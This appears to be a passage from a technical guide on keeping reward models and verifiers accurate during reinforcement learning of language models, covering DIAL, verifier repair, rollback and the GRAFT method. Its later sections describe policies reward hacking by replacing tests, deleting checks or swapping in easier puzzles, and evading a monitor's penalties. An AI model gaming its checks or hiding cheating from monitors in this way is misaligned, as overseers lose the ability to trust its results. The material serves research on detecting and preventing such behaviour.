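The direct way to update a reward model is to label the policy's latest answers and retrain on them. One alternative is to apply importance weighting to old labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) introduced another, DIAL, which uses labelled old answers and unlabelled new ones.

The reward model turns each answer into an embedding and computes a reward from it. DIAL trains the model to rank the old labelled pairs correctly while making the embeddings of old and new answers hard to tell apart. A second component, the critic, estimates the distance between the two sets of embeddings, and the reward model learns to reduce it. If the embeddings overlap, what the model learned from the old labels may also apply to the new answers.

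One experiment tested DIAL during reinforcement learning, with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model as the policy and 227 prompts that it should either answer or refuse. Some prompts only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. After each of 20 passes through the prompts, the policy wrote one new response to each prompt, and DIAL adapted the reward model to these responses. A larger Llama model judged whether the policy had complied or refused, which gave the true reward. Over three seeds, the true reward rose faster with DIAL than with a fixed reward model and was higher on held-out prompts.

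This is encouraging, but the task was small and had only two desired behaviours, and they did not report how the reward model's error rates changed. DIAL also has no labels to check whether it has matched new answers with the right old ones. Wu and Choudhury give an example in which the model aligns fruit with vegetables and learns the wrong rule. A similar problem arises if the share of good answers changes. If half of the old answers were good and 90% of the new ones are, matching the two sets completely would force some good new answers to resemble bad old ones. A new kind of exploit could also come to resemble a good old answer, so a team would still need to label some current answers after each adaptation.

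### A repair starts a new series

The old error rates don't apply to a repaired verifier, so the team has to measure them again, restart any running statistical test, and update the rates in any correction formula. The policy also starts adapting to the repaired verifier, so low error rates measured right after the repair may not last. Gupta and Joshi's reporting protocol includes the verifier's version and answer-extraction settings. Recording these with every verdict lets a team separate the verdicts made before a repair from those made after it.

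After repairing a verifier, the team can re-score stored answers to connect the error rates measured before and after the repair. It runs the old and new verifiers on answers from several checkpoints and compares their verdicts with the same reference verdicts. This made-up example shows each verifier's false positive rate (FPR) for a repair at step 400.

| | Answers from step 200 | Answers from step 400 | Answers from step 500 |
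|---|---|---|---|
| Old verifier | 5% | 30% | 34% |
| New verifier | 4% | 8% | 15% |

The column for step 400 shows that the repair cut the FPR from 30% to 8%. The bottom row shows that the repaired verifier's FPR then rose to 15% by step 500 because the policy's answers changed. A chart that tracked only the verifier in use at the time would show 30% before the repair and 15% at step 500, which would look like steady improvement.

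Comparing two verifiers on the same answers takes few labels if they rarely disagree, because wherever they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Suppose they disagree on 90 of 2,000 stored answers. The new verifier rejects 80 that the old one accepted, and 70 of those answers are wrong. It accepts 10 that the old one rejected, and 4 of those are wrong. Labelling these 90 answers shows that the new verifier makes 66 fewer false acceptances and 4 more false rejections. The team needs to label other answers only to turn these counts into rates.

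When comparing the repaired verifier with the old one, the team should run the old one twice to see how often its verdicts change, because a judging model may grade the same answer differently each time. The team should also test the repair on answers that weren't used to design it, because a filter for one known phrase will always do well on answers that contain that phrase.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint, or stopping

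Training with a repaired verifier may not fix a policy that exploits the old flaw in almost every answer. If 99% of answers contain the exploit, only about 8% of groups of eight include an answer without it. The repaired verifier rejects every answer in the other groups, so the policy learns nothing from them. If half of the answers contain the exploit, nearly every group includes an answer without it, and training can continue as long as some of these are correct.

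Returning to an earlier checkpoint without repairing the verifier only delays the problem. In the earlier example, where the odds of an exploit doubled every 20 steps, a team that returned from step 200 to step 100 and kept the old verifier would probably be in the same position 100 steps later. Using a correct verifier for some of the steps can prevent a collapse, but in the arithmetic experiments the policies kept the trigger.

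The team should also be careful with answers saved from the abandoned part of the run. Gupta and Joshi report in *Countdown-Code* that six models first learned from example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of them began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Selecting the examples by their true reward removed this effect.

Stopping makes sense if J has fallen to zero or below. In the theory of *Rate or Fate?*, further training doesn't improve the policy when J is zero and makes it worse when J is negative. A small positive J is also a warning. If an audit estimates J at 0.1 with a standard error of 0.1, the team can't be confident that training still helps, and a correction that divides by J could be far too large. Stopping is also reasonable if the reference score has peaked and a repair would take more effort than the remaining improvement is worth.

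### Penalties from a monitor that makes mistakes

Instead of changing the verifier, a team can add a monitor that subtracts reward when it detects a known exploit. Adding a monitor changes the reward, just as repairing the verifier does, and the policy can learn to evade the monitor.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing the cheating a monitor catches can leave the policy cheating in ways the monitor misses. It used Qwen3-8B on the puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, where the policy could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, deleting the check that each number is used once, or substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every case of the first trick and none of the other two. With a penalty on flagged answers, the policy stopped replacing the test but deleted the check in about 26% of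 its answers, so someone relying on the monitor would have concluded that the cheating had stopped. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

Their alternative, called GRAFT and published in October 2026, uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from an answer and leaves the reward alone. It works as follows:

1. The team freezes the model and adds two small sets of new parameters, the "retain" adapter and the "forget" adapter.
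2. The policy writes answers with both adapters switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, the update changes only the forget adapter, at double strength. Otherwise it changes both.
4. After training, the team removes the forget adapter.

Evading the monitor doesn't increase the policy's reward, so training doesn't specifically reinforce undetected cheating. In the main experiment, the team also trained the retain adapter by itself on separate programming problems where cheating was impossible.

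| Model | Share of answers that cheat |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with a reward penalty | about 26% |
| Two adapters, both updated on every answer, one then removed | about 22% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.6% |

Before an adapter was removed, the GRAFT models replaced the test in up to 38% of answers. Afterwards, they solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model in a version where cheating was impossible. The third row shows that removing an adapter isn't enough by itself, and that it worked here because flagged answers had been sent to only one of the adapters.

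The undetected tricks never became common, probably because the policy was already earning full reward with the detected one. Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms but have little evidence for them. GRAFT could fail if the forget adapter learns something too specific to cover undetected exploits, or if the policy cheats in every answer, leaving no honest answers to learn from. In six simpler environments, GRAFT reduced cheating more than any other method they tried, though a penalty often led to better performance on the intended task.

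The GRAFT experiments used settings in which penalties were known to fail, and their monitors were simple rules, so the results don't show how GRAFT would work with a judging model as the monitor. GRAFT can reduce cheating that the frozen model already shows. A separate experiment used a version of GRAFT to fine-tune Qwen3-32B on example solutions to programming tasks. When told to cheat, the original model cheated on about 30% of the test tasks and the GRAFT-trained model on none. But in the main experiment the starting model rarely cheated, so a team that discovers error drift halfway through a run would be safer applying GRAFT from a checkpoint where the exploit is still rare. An audit would then need answers generated without the forget adapter, because the training answers come from a policy that the team will not deploy.
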